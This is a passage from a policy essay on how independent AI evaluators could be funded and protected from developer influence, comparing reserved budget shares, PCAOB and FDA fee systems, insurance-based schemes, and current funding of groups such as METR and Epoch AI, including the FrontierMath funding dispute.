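In agriculture the ministry did take control, but different problems followed. By the late 1980s, new government guidance on managing contractors had led it to break large research programmes into small projects with narrow objectives. Parker recalls that the number of scientists on the ministry's staff roughly tripled, but they spent so much time arranging contracts that they had little left to analyse the results. When the government cut the departments' research funding by about 30%, private companies took up only a limited amount of the abandoned work. Parker infers that the ministry had not been very good at choosing research the industry wanted. He is giving a personal account, and he also credits Rothschild with making publicly funded research more accountable.

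It is harder to tell how much independent work the surcharge protected. One weakness of its design was that a contractor whose customers cut their orders by 30% would also lose 30% of its surcharge income. An evaluation body that relied on such a surcharge would therefore have less money for its own studies if a client it had annoyed cut its orders.

### Self-chosen research at American national laboratories

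The 17 national laboratories of the US Department of Energy have long set aside money for their own ideas. The Atomic Energy Commission, which originally ran the laboratories, let them choose some of their own work so they could respond to new developments and keep talented staff. The department formalised the practice in 1985 and renamed it laboratory-directed research and development in 1991.

Each laboratory charges a percentage on the work it performs, as part of its overhead, and spends the money on projects that its own staff propose. Other agencies also pay the charge on work done for them, and they see the amount in the proposal before they agree to pay. In 2025, the laboratories spent $1.01 billion, or 4.25% of their costs, on 2,648 such projects, an average of about $380,000 each (Department of Energy, *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress*, 2026). The rate was 4.03% in 2023 (Department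 of Energy, 2024).

Congress has changed the limits on laboratory-directed research several times. It once allowed up to 8%, the figure still in the U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development* (2018), but a later law lowered the ceiling to 6%, which Congress restated in December 2025 in the U.S. Code's *Funding for laboratory directed research and development*. For the national security laboratories, which design nuclear weapons, a 2015 amendment replaced a 6% ceiling with a range. The U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* requires that each of them receive between 5% and 7% of its national security funding for such research.

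The ceiling protects the customers, and only the 5% minimum protects the laboratories' own research. In 2025 the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) spent between 5.5% and 5.9% of their costs on this research. At other laboratories, the rate ranged from 0.74% at Fermilab, which runs particle accelerators, to 5.90% at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. A low rate may just mean that a laboratory has other priorities, but without a minimum, these limits would not stop the share from shrinking to almost nothing. An organisation can also divert the money to other uses. In 2016 Congress created a pilot programme to stop the laboratories from spending it on overhead, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

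The sponsor still has some influence over these projects. The department reviews each proposal and must concur before work begins. It describes this as a check that the project complies with its policy, but it can block a study by withholding concurrence. Each laboratory also reviews whether its projects are relevant to the customers whose payments fund them. In 2025 the laboratories concluded that spending on relevant projects at least matched customers' contributions in each of three categories: defence, homeland security and everything else. This was fairly easy to achieve because one project could count as relevant to more than one category.

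A rule like that could harm an evaluation body, because a developer could object that it did not benefit from a study of its product's failures. As the department describes them, its reviews cover cost, quality and relevance, but not whether any project challenged the sponsor's plans. The programme is therefore good evidence that an organisation can set aside a fixed percentage for decades, but weak evidence that it will spend the money on work that challenges its sponsor.

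### Dividing $20 million

In another invented example, the institute has a yearly budget of $20 million, half from the ministry and half from the companies. The ministry and the companies each fill a reserved share of $6 million. That leaves $5 million for own-initiative work and $3 million for replication (repeating earlier studies) and investigating incidents.

Each side thus controls 60% of what it pays. The own-initiative share, at 25% of the budget, is much larger than Rothschild's surcharge or the American laboratories' percentage. A higher figure seems reasonable because a laboratory can manage with a small fund for new ideas, while an evaluation body's own share may be the only way to pay for a study that neither funder wants. Still, the precedents don't show that funders would accept 25%.

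Suppose one company, which pays $5 million, withdraws after a bad report. The table shows three ways to divide the loss, in millions of dollars.

| Share | Before | Own-initiative work takes the whole loss | All shares shrink by a quarter | Every payment is split 60/25/15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Companies | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Own initiative | 5 | 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
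| Replication and incidents | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

If all the shares shrink in proportion when the company leaves, the own-initiative share loses $1.25 million and keeps $3.75 million. A director might well make that share take the whole loss instead, because the remaining funders expect their studies and no outsider is waiting for the institute's own. The company could then end all the studies that no funder controls just by leaving, while the other companies kept their full $6 million. This would make its threat to leave very powerful, whereas proportional cuts make the threat much weaker.

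Proportional cuts are a little unfair to the ministry, which still pays $10 million but loses $1.5 million worth of its own studies. The institute could instead split every payment the same way: 60% to the payer's side, 25% to own-initiative work and 15% to replication and incidents. The own-initiative share would again be $3.75 million, but the rest of the loss would fall mostly on the side that had left. However, the ministry would then fill twice as much of the programme as the companies, and they might trust the institute less as a result.

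The cut to research would be deeper than these figures show, because some costs don't fall when a payer leaves. Lord Kennet complained in 1977 that officials who cut research budgets forgot about overheads. If rent, security and administration take a fifth of each share before the withdrawal, the own-initiative share's research money falls from $4 million to $2.75 million, or by 31%. Long commitments or a compulsory levy would make such withdrawals rarer, but the institute should still write the rule for sharing losses before any company leaves, because afterwards everyone will know which rule protects their own studies.

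### Rules for all the shares

A reserved share should let a party choose a subject for study, but not the wording of the question. A company might propose to test whether its model gives correct doses in textbook cases. The ministry would learn more from knowing how often a nurse who followed the model's advice would harm a patient. The proposer should therefore describe the decision or problem it has in mind, and the institute should write the final question and choose the method. RAND's study of bomber bases was valuable largely because the analysts changed the question they had been given.

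The institute could abuse this power by rewriting every proposal until it effectively controlled all the shares, much as the Medical Research Council came to control the health department's share. To limit this, the institute should have to explain how the final question still addresses the proposer's problem. If the proposer disagrees, it can withdraw the study and spend the money on another, and the institute should publish both versions of the question. The other parties may comment on a draft but not block it.

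All studies should go through the same quality review, by reviewers the proposer did not choose. They should consider whether the method can answer the question and whether the budget is realistic. They should not reject a study because they find it unimportant, since that would make the review another veto. Own-initiative studies need this review as much as the others, because staff may favour their own ideas.

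Evaluators can also become attached to their earlier conclusions. In the 1977 Lords debate, another speaker described a government laboratory that had advised in favour of the hovercraft. When supporters of a competing vessel, the hydrofin, asked the government for help, it sent their design to the same laboratory, and they doubted that they would get a fair hearing. The speaker did not know whether they were right, but the story is a good reason to have different people repeat a contested study. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a protected reserve for such repeat studies, which neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto.

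The duty to publish should also be the same for every share. The institute would list each study before it begins and publish a full report within a fixed period after it ends. The same redaction rules would apply whoever proposed the study. Neither a company nor the ministry should be able to withhold a study. Otherwise, a company could fill its share with ten studies and release only the three that made its model look good, which is roughly how selective publication distorted the evidence on antidepressants.

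If the payer gets unspent money back, a company can save money by proposing nothing. If the money goes to the institute's own share, funders will rush to spend it on anything. British officials did something similar when, as Parker recalls, they had to commission more and smaller projects to make sure the budget was spent. It seems best to let a party carry money over for one year and then move what remains into the replication and incident fund, which no party fills. Lord Kennet wanted to go further and let research councils keep their savings in a bank account, with permission to overdraw.

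Emergencies need their own rule because they can crowd out all other work, as the US Navy's analysts found in 1946. The institute could release money from the incident fund when a written condition is met, such as a report of serious harm to a patient. It should keep part of the fund, perhaps $1 million of the $3 million, for replication even in a year with many emergencies. If the rest of the fund ran out, the institute could borrow up to a tenth of each of the other three shares, or $1.7 million in total, and repay it the next year. The ministry and the companies would then bear most of the cost of an emergency, which would otherwise fall entirely on the own-initiative share.

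### How parties can abuse the shares

Even with these rules, a party can stay within its share and still weaken the programme. Four kinds of abuse seem most likely, and an outsider should be able to find traces of each in published records.

| Abuse | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial proposals | Outsiders can predict almost every result, and no decision changes | The proposer states in advance which result would change which decision |
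| Vote trading | Both funders drop awkward subjects in the same round | Funders submit sealed proposals, and the institute publishes any later withdrawals |
| Overruns that consume the own-initiative share | The institute's own studies start late or lose staff | The share that caused an overrun pays for it the next year |
| Narrow questions | The programme has many small studies, each with important exclusions | The institute sets the scope and lists what each study leaves out |

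A trivial study wastes money and may also produce an easy favourable result with the institute's name on it. But it can be hard to tell a trivial study from a useful confirmation, and several predictable results in a row prove little. The institute could ask a few outside experts to forecast the results before each study starts. If they are nearly always right about one company's proposals and often wrong about everyone else's, the company should have to explain its choices. Reviewers should not have the power to reject a study as trivial, because they could use it against any proposal they disliked.

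Reserved shares leave the funders no votes to trade, but they can still agree to leave out studies that the other side doesn't want. The ministry might drop a study of children's doses if the companies drop one on how badly hospitals have trained their staff, and neither list would look suspicious. Sealed proposals make such a deal harder to enforce, but they can't prevent funders from agreeing privately. The own-initiative share offers better protection, as long as the institute's staff know what the users need and aren't part of the deal.

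Overruns can use up much of the own-initiative share without anyone intending it. If the ministry's and companies' studies all cost 20% more than planned, the excess is $2.4 million, nearly half of that share. The accounts may not show this, because the institute can lend its best analysts to a late study while their salaries stay under the original heading. It should therefore publish the staff time spent on each share as well as the money. Charging an overrun to the share it came from also gives the study's proposer a reason to keep it under control.

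Narrow questions can have innocent causes too. A small study is easier to price, supervise and finish on time, which is partly why British contracts moved towards small studies. Hansard (1977) records an early worry that the customer-contractor system would multiply small schemes at the expense of good big ones. A minimum size for most studies would help a little, but it is probably more useful for each report to state prominently what it excluded. If the ministry asks only about doses for adults, the report should include a warning to hospitals that it did not cover children, and the institute can pay for the children's study from its own share.

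## Collecting the money and assigning the work

Reserved shares divide money that an evaluation body already has. In the last section's example, a company that paid a quarter of the institute's budget could still withdraw its funding after an unfavorable report, and the rule for sharing the loss only determined which studies lost funding. The institute would be safer if the law required the company to pay, or if somebody else already held the company's money when the study began.

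Any arrangement for funding evaluators has to settle who pays, how much, who holds the money, who picks the evaluator and when the evaluator gets paid. Regulators and companies outside AI have tried several combinations, and the AI proposals draw on many of them.

### Who pays

Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI developers pay, because developers create the risks and profit from the products. They cite Shavell's economic argument that people who engage in risky activities know the most about the dangers but may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. Companies that only use AI would start paying once evaluators assessed their systems too.

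Besides the Health Effects Institute, Kalkar and colleagues draw on five existing schemes:

| Scheme | Who pays | What the money buys | Who picks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), United States | Public companies and broker-dealers, by law | Supervision of the firms that audit them | Each company still hires its own auditor |
| Drug user fees, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Drug companies, by law | The FDA's review of clinical trial results | The FDA uses its own reviewers, but the company arranges the trials |
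| Skilled-person reviews, UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | The financial firm under review | One review by an outside expert | The FCA or the firm |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, by choice | A board that hears users' appeals about content | A trust holds the members' contracts |
| International Accord | Clothing brands that sign up | Safety programmes for garment workers | The Accord runs its own programmes |

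The PCAOB and the FDA show that a government can make a whole industry pay for oversight, but neither body hires the people who do the original testing. A company chooses and pays the auditor who checks its accounts, and the PCAOB then inspects some of that auditor's work. The FDA's reviewers depend on trials that the drug's maker usually designed and paid for. A pool that hired AI evaluators directly would therefore go further than either precedent.

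In the Accord, the brands that pay are clients that buy clothes from the factories but don't own them. Brundage and colleagues mention a similar option for AI, in which businesses that use it in high-stakes or regulated sectors would pay for audits. In the dosing example, those businesses would be the hospitals. A hospital has good reason to want an accurate report before it buys a model, but perhaps less once it has bought one and trained its staff to use it.

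The Accord, Meta's trust and the fund proposed in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) all depend on companies that volunteer. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum convene its founding members and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund, with foundations adding more. This could start without new legislation. But a developer that stayed out would avoid contributing and might also escape scrutiny, and the companies with the most to hide would be the most likely to stay out. Kalkar and colleagues want legislation that makes payment compulsory and collects it in advance.

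### Setting the amount

A scheme can set a budget and divide it among the payers, or set a rate and accept whatever it raises. It can also charge for each piece of work.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) bases its fees on its budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets and supervises the board, approved a budget of $362.1 million for this year (SEC, 2026). Fees supply $306.0 million of that, including $280.3 million from public companies. Under the PCAOB's *Section 7. Funding*, each company's share depends on its market value as a fraction of the total for all paying companies, so doubling every share price would not change what any company pays. A company with 1% of the total would pay about $2.8 million, and most companies worth less than $75 million pay nothing.

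Koivula and Tlaie would instead set the levy at a fixed rate, such as 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that this would cost each leading company roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they compare with the average audit fees of large American companies. The levy would grow automatically as developers invested more.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, by a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results. At the proposed rate, the levy on all of it would be:

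$725 billion × 0.0005 = $362.5 million

This happens to be almost exactly the PCAOB's budget. The amount is an upper bound for these four companies, because they also build warehouses, offices and data centres for ordinary cloud customers. The levy would raise about $91 million if a quarter of the spending counted as AI development, and about $36 million if a tenth did.

Even $91 million would be a lot for this field. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organisations dedicated to frontier AI safety evaluation employed only a few hundred people on that work, and that Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest, received £66 million a year. A fund with $360 million might at first struggle to find enough competent evaluators.

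Capital spending is also awkward to tax. A tax on it catches companies that own data centres but can miss developers that rent computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic do on a large scale, since rent is usually an operating cost. The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would work better. It counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company's accountants classify it. The bill uses this figure to decide which companies its rules cover, not to charge them. Its strictest category starts at $10 billion of such spending over three years and $5 billion in revenue. A 0.05% levy would cost a developer at that spending threshold $5 million over the three years.

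The definition still leaves room for argument, because only the developer knows what its engineers and computers were doing. Market value is much easier to check, and the PCAOB takes it from commercial data services. A levy on AI spending would need its own auditors, which would add to its cost.

Charging for each piece of work avoids the question of what counts as AI spending. Kalkar and colleagues would base an evaluation fee on the expected workload, which depends on the family of models, any material changes to them, the access needed and the complexity of the assessment. They would also use a sliding scale, like the Accord's, so that smaller firms paid less. This seems fair, but charging by workload gives a developer a financial reason to insist that an update is minor or that a simple test would do. Broad price bands would weaken that incentive, because most extra tests would not move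 a developer into a higher band.

### Who holds the money

A company that pays an evaluator directly can delay payment or dispute the invoice. Paying through an intermediary prevents this, provided that the company can't get the money back.

Meta funds its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust. The trust began with $130 million for six years, or about $22 million a year, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The trust's legal entity, not Meta, holds the contracts with board members, and separate trustees with fixed terms must agree before anyone ends a contract. Meta therefore can't sack a member who rules against it, but it decides whether to top up the trust when the money runs out.

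An endowment could remove that dependence, but it would be expensive. The institute in the example would need about $500 million, invested at 4% above inflation, to spend $20 million a year indefinitely. A company might prefer to give $20 million each year, partly because it could stop giving.

The PCAOB collects its own fees. *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025), which opposes the board's abolition, quotes the law that created the board as a private corporation, under which its receipts "shall not be considered public monies of the United States". Congress doesn't have to appropriate money for the board each year. The FDA, by contrast, can collect and spend drug fees only as Congress's annual spending laws allow.

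For AI, Kalkar and colleagues propose an administrator that would collect the fees and then choose and pay the evaluators. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern it. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and it would publish an independent audit of its accounts every year. It would keep the money in five accounts:

- Core verification would pay for planned evaluations and monitoring.
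- A protected reserve would pay for replication, retesting and the response to incidents.
- Shared methods and new entrants would get open, time-limited grants, for example for training or for reusable tests.
- Public reporting would cover the work of compiling and publishing aggregate findings.
- Administration and oversight would cover matters such as security, appeals and financial audits.

Separate accounts make it harder for an urgent evaluation to use up the money for replication. But the proposal doesn't say how large each account should be, so an administrator could technically comply with it by keeping a tiny reserve. None of the five accounts is an own-initiative share, though the methods grants come closest. A legislature that adopted this plan could add one as a sixth account, with a minimum percentage.

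### Who picks the evaluator

Either the FCA or the firm under review can appoint the expert for a skilled-person review. Letting the firm choose is quicker if it already knows a suitable expert, but it gives experts a reason to please firms that might hire them. For AI, Kalkar and colleagues would use similar reviews only for additional assessments, with an independently approved scope and budget.

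In ordinary cases, their administrator would run a competition among independent verification organisations (private evaluators that a government has licensed or designated). Each bidder would submit an evaluation plan. An allocation committee would first check whether each bidder had the expertise, staff and security to do the work, then compare prices only among those that qualified. Past quality reviews would count too. A developer could object to the winner because of a documented conflict of interest or missing qualification, but couldn't name a replacement.

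Koivula and Tlaie's fund would also select and pay the assessors. They propose limiting how long an assessor can work with one company and creating a protected channel for reporting interference. The limit should probably be several years, with an overlap between the outgoing and incoming assessors, because each new assessor has to learn the company's systems.

Some people think developers should keep the right to choose their evaluators. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that licensed evaluators would have an incentive to excel because each would build a track record, and developers would avoid those known to be slow, incompetent or expensive.

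This is true of some kinds of quality, since a developer loses time and money if its evaluator is disorganised. But a developer may care much less than the people its model might injure about whether the evaluator finds faults. An evaluator could be quick, cheap and pleasant to work with and still miss the fault that matters, and its next customer would have no reason to complain. The bill's supporters would have to rely on the government to revoke the licences of such evaluators. The bill also provides for a separate annual audit of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, and it lets the developer hire and pay the auditor. It forbids either to have a financial interest in the other, but the auditor would still have a reason to please the developer in order to be hired again the next year.

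### When the evaluator gets paid

Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators in stages: after they finish collecting data, after they deliver evidence that others can inspect, and after they submit the final assessment. The administrator would accept the work if certified evaluators had done it and had either followed their approved plan or documented and justified any changes. Evaluators would earn no more for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

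The second prohibition, on paying a bonus for each fault found, is easy to overlook. Such a bonus would reward evaluators for splitting one fault into five or reporting trivial ones, and developers could fairly complain. Paying evaluators to follow a plan is safer, but it may discourage them from pursuing something unexpected, so the administrator would need to approve changes to the plan quickly and pay for the extra days.

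Payment by stages could also give a developer some control over when the evaluator gets paid. Suppose the first payment is due when the evaluator has collected the usage logs, and the developer takes four months to supply them. A small nonprofit might have to choose between laying off staff and accepting incomplete logs. The administrator could avoid this by paying part of the money at the start and releasing each later payment on a fixed date if the evaluator shows that it asked for the material on time. The administrator could then charge the developer for the delay.

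### Letting insurers hire the evaluators

These rules are all meant to stop evaluators from being too lenient. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes giving the job to insurers, who would lose money if they were too lenient. The government would require developers to buy liability insurance, which pays the people they harm. The insurer would assess the developer directly or hire a specialist firm to do so, and could refuse to continue the cover unless the developer fixed a problem. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or the public release of a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment.

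He points to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed to know whether electrical equipment could cause fires in the buildings they insured. American car insurers similarly fund an institute that rates cars for safety. In his proposal, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, so it wouldn't need to judge the models.

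Brundage and colleagues also think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. But they find little empirical evidence about any of the alternatives and don't recommend one. Their caution seems justified, because there are two serious difficulties.

The first concerns data. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer has about a 90% chance of seeing none in ten years. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, that figure rises to about 99%. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore hardly helps an insurer tell the two risks apart, although one is ten times the other. The think tank CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a related problem with companies that use AI. Insurers can't see which models these customers run or whether their safety controls exist, so they can't price for customers who become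 careless once insured, or for the tendency of the riskiest customers to want the most cover.

Weil replies that insurers have never waited for complete records. They covered satellite launches before there was any history of losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. They can charge more where evidence is thin, which would give developers a reason to accept better evaluation. These examples show that insurers can offer cover without much data, but not that they will price it correctly. The nuclear example is also less encouraging because the American law that supported the nuclear insurance pools limited liability and provided government backing.

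The other difficulty is that an insurer can lose only the money it has. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its insurer has $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million. A thorough evaluation that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to the public but only $5 million to the insurer, which would be unlikely to pay $20 million for it.

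Weil accepts this limit. His proposal covers harms that private capital can pay for, and he argues that many precautions against those harms, such as tighter security and containment, also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. For larger harms, he suggests making every frontier developer pay part of the damages when one causes a disaster, and having the government share losses, as it does for terrorism.

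Other proposals would change who bears the risk. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory government indemnity scheme that would charge developers according to risk and bypass private insurers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds. Investors would provide money in advance, so it would already be available if a defined disaster occurred. They would receive regular payments from the developer but lose their money in such a disaster.

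In a later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout favours a specialised insurer or a mutual (an insurer that its policyholders own) and would bar developers from meeting the requirement with an insurer they wholly own. Without that exclusion, a developer could pay its own subsidiary to approve it. Trout works for an AI insurance company and has a stake in the subject, although the company didn't fund the paper.

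Insurance would also bias the choice of studies toward harms that lead to claims. If an AI tutor slowly made thousands of pupils worse at arithmetic, individual families might be unable to prove it in court, and the insurer would have little reason to pay for a study. Compulsory insurance could usefully supplement a pooled fund, but it would not replace one.

### When a payer refuses, lobbies or runs short

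Any of these schemes would probably work if everyone paid willingly and nobody objected to the results. The table shows what each offers when some refuse to pay or object to the results.

| Scheme | A payer refuses | A payer lobbies | Income falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB fee | The auditor can't approve its accounts | The SEC controls the budget | The board recalculates every company's bill the next year |
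| Drug user fees | The FDA won't review its application | Industry negotiates the performance goals | The FDA adjusts its fees to meet a revenue target |
| FCA review | The regulator can act against the firm | The firm may get to appoint the expert | There is no shared pool to shrink |
| Meta's trust | Meta can't withdraw money but can stop adding it | Trustees protect the members' contracts | The trust spends what it has left |
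| International Accord | The brand can stay out | Unions share control with the brands | Other brands pay more or programmes shrink |
| Kalkar and colleagues' pool | The law enforces payment | A separate committee assigns the work | The administrator uses reserves |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | The developer can stay out | An independent nonprofit runs the fund | Income falls with AI investment |
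| Weil's insurance | The developer breaks the law if it has no cover | The developer can look for a gentler insurer | Insurers may leave the market |

The PCAOB has the best way of dealing with companies that refuse to pay. Payment is due within 30 days of the invoice, and interest then runs at 6% a year. After 90 days and a second invoice, the board may report the company to the SEC. The quicker penalty comes through the company's auditor, which, according to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, may not sign a clean opinion on the company's accounts until it has checked that the company owes no overdue fee. A company disputing its bill is exempt, and one that needs the opinion for an official filing can get a short extension. The auditor may take the company's word that it has paid, but the board can easily check this against its own records.

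This works because a public company needs its audit anyway. An AI fund could work the same way only if developers needed an evaluation for something they valued, such as selling to the government. If evaluation were optional, a developer that disliked the fee could avoid it by skipping the evaluation.

Refusal to pay would also hurt an AI fund more than the PCAOB. An early round of PCAOB bills went to more than 8,500 companies, and the largest 1,000 owed 87% of the money, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*, so a single holdout would be only a nuisance. If five developers each paid a fifth of an AI fund, one holdout would remove 20% of its income until the legal dispute was settled. The other four would each have to pay 25% more to fill the gap, and they might well join the lawsuit instead.

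### Lobbying and capture

Drug companies have an open way to influence how the FDA works. Congress renews the fees they pay the agency every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates performance goals with the industry, including how quickly it should review applications. Patients' and consumers' groups meet the agency separately. Companies that pay for a service can reasonably ask for it to be prompt, and sick people benefit when good drugs are approved quickly, but a deadline leaves reviewers less time to pursue a worrying result. If AI developers negotiate similar goals, they should be able to negotiate how soon an evaluation starts, but the evaluator should decide how long it takes.

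The PCAOB's budget process shows how much power lies with whoever approves a budget, because the SEC had several chances to shape the figure before the board voted. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the board sent an outline in March 2025, received guidance, submitted a preliminary budget and got a formal response from the SEC in November. The board adopted its budget in December, and the SEC approved it in January.

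The resulting budget was 9.4% smaller than the year before, and the fee was 18.4% smaller. In June 2025 a commentator had told CFO Dive that the SEC could weaken the board by rejecting its fee or forcing it to cut its budget. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, presented the cut as fiscal discipline and said the fee "functions as a tax" on companies. He may be right that the board could spend less. The budget also includes large pay cuts for the board's members, but their five salaries can't account for most of a $37.6 million reduction. No evidence here shows that a company asked for the cut because of a particular inspection, but a company that wanted weaker inspections would know it could ask the SEC to cut the board's budget.

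In May 2025, the House of Representatives went further, voting 215 to 214 for a bill that would have ended the board's funding and moved its work to the SEC (Journal of Accountancy, *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*). The SEC would not have been allowed to collect the fees (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into Byrd Rule Wall in Senate*, 2025). The plan failed because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it needed 60 votes. Companies had to pay the board's fee even if they didn't want to, but Congress could still repeal it.

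The SEC also appoints the board's members. Its new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, retired in 2019 after forty years at the accounting firm EY (SEC, 2026). His experience should help him understand audits, and he had been gone from the firm for more than six years when he was appointed. But EY is one of the largest firms the board inspects. Bodies that evaluate AI will have the same difficulty for some time, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

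These are good reasons to worry about the administrator that Kalkar and colleagues propose, which would set out the contracts, assign the evaluators and pay them. A developer that captured it would influence every evaluation, whereas in today's market a developer that wins over one evaluator still has to worry about the others. The proposal places the administrator under the body that licenses evaluators. Although the two would have separate governance, a government that wanted more lenient reports could pressure both.

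It seems better to have one administrator with less discretion than several that developers could choose among, because those would compete to be lenient. For example, the administrator could choose the evaluator by lot from all the bidders that met the technical standard at a reasonable price. Lobbyists could still try to influence the standard, but they would have to do so in public and without knowing which evaluator would benefit. Legislators could also fix a minimum budget for several years, so that the body approving the budget couldn't cut it below that level in response to one unwelcome report.

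### Bad years

If the PCAOB collects more than its approved budget, it must use the surplus to reduce the next year's fee. This stops the board from overcharging companies, but it also stops it from saving the surplus for a bad year. The government's budget office has also decided that a 2011 law on automatic spending cuts applies to the board, although its fees aren't legally public money. As a result, the board must set aside $20.6 million this year, or 5.7% of its budget. The $22.8 million it set aside in 2025 becomes available in 2026, so the law mostly delays the board's spending.

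An AI fund would need a larger reserve, especially if it relied on a levy on investment. If the four companies' capital spending fell by 30% in one year, from $725 billion to $507.5 billion, the most a 0.05% levy could raise would fall from $362.5 million to about $254 million. The models they had already released would still be in use, and companies short of money might also cut their own safety staff. Charging the levy on three-year average spending would reduce the first year's fall to about 10%, which would give the fund time to draw on its reserve or ask for a higher rate.

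Insurance can fail more abruptly, since insurers may stop offering cover after a large claim. If all of them did, compulsory insurance would become a ban on frontier development, and the government would have to enforce the ban, suspend the requirement or provide the insurance itself.

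## How AI evaluators are paid and given access today

Most of the levies, pools and insurance schemes proposed for AI have not yet been set up. As of the end of 2026, developers do most of the testing themselves, and outside evaluators rely on donations, free access to models and, in some cases, fees from the developers. An evaluator that refuses developers' money still needs their permission to examine an unreleased model.

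### Who funds the tests behind a model's release

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks and the tests used to assess them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the evaluator and its funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly in different developers' cards, and some had taken money from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

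Funding for the outside evaluations came largely from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. The study found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than it would have been if distributed at random.

These figures are a rough guide to influence. A count gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a months-long investigation and misses any evaluation that a developer left out of its card. The study also notes that it covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so developers may pay for more outside work than it shows. Funding may be concentrated because few foundations care about the subject, but if one or two of them changed their priorities, several evaluators could lose funding at once.

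### METR's donors and Epoch AI's main funder

METR has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. The project raised about $38 million for a collaboration between METR and RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The donors METR now lists include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

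METR also takes no payment for its risk assessments. But Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (the units companies use to measure model usage), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks, depends much more on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more. Grants from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, total $47.8 million since June 2022, or about 96% of the donations listed with an amount. A single grant of $22.7 million from October 2026 makes up nearly half of Coefficient's total, but even without it, Coefficient's share would be 92%. These percentages exclude smaller gifts and Epoch's income from paid work.

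Epoch's paid work has included evaluating models for Google DeepMind and xAI and working on benchmarks with OpenAI and Anthropic. It says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and spends any profit mainly on its public research. It doesn't publish its fees, so outsiders can't calculate how much income it would lose if one of these companies left.

Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, arguing that any gains would give it more money in the situations where its work matters most. A small holding in a diversified portfolio probably gives Epoch little reason to bias a benchmark result. Still, Anthropic's rule that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates would be easier to apply if Epoch left AI developers out of the portfolio.

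The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so it does not need donations or fees from developers. It also helps fund METR, a nonprofit, so a cut to its budget could affect METR as well as the government's own testing.

### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch had not told the public or many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper only after that announcement, and in January 2025 a complaint on the forum LessWrong drew wide attention to the funding.

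Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, conceded that Epoch should have been more open with the contributors. He said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding until around when o3 launched. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train its models on them.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke this agreement. But when OpenAI announced its own score, people comparing models had no way to know that it had paid for the test and held most of the answers. Epoch then explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems that OpenAI had commissioned, and arranged to withhold the solutions to about 50 problems from the company. In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. The released version differed from the one OpenAI had tested, and OpenAI may have let its version use more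 computing power, so the gap between the scores isn't evidence of cheating.

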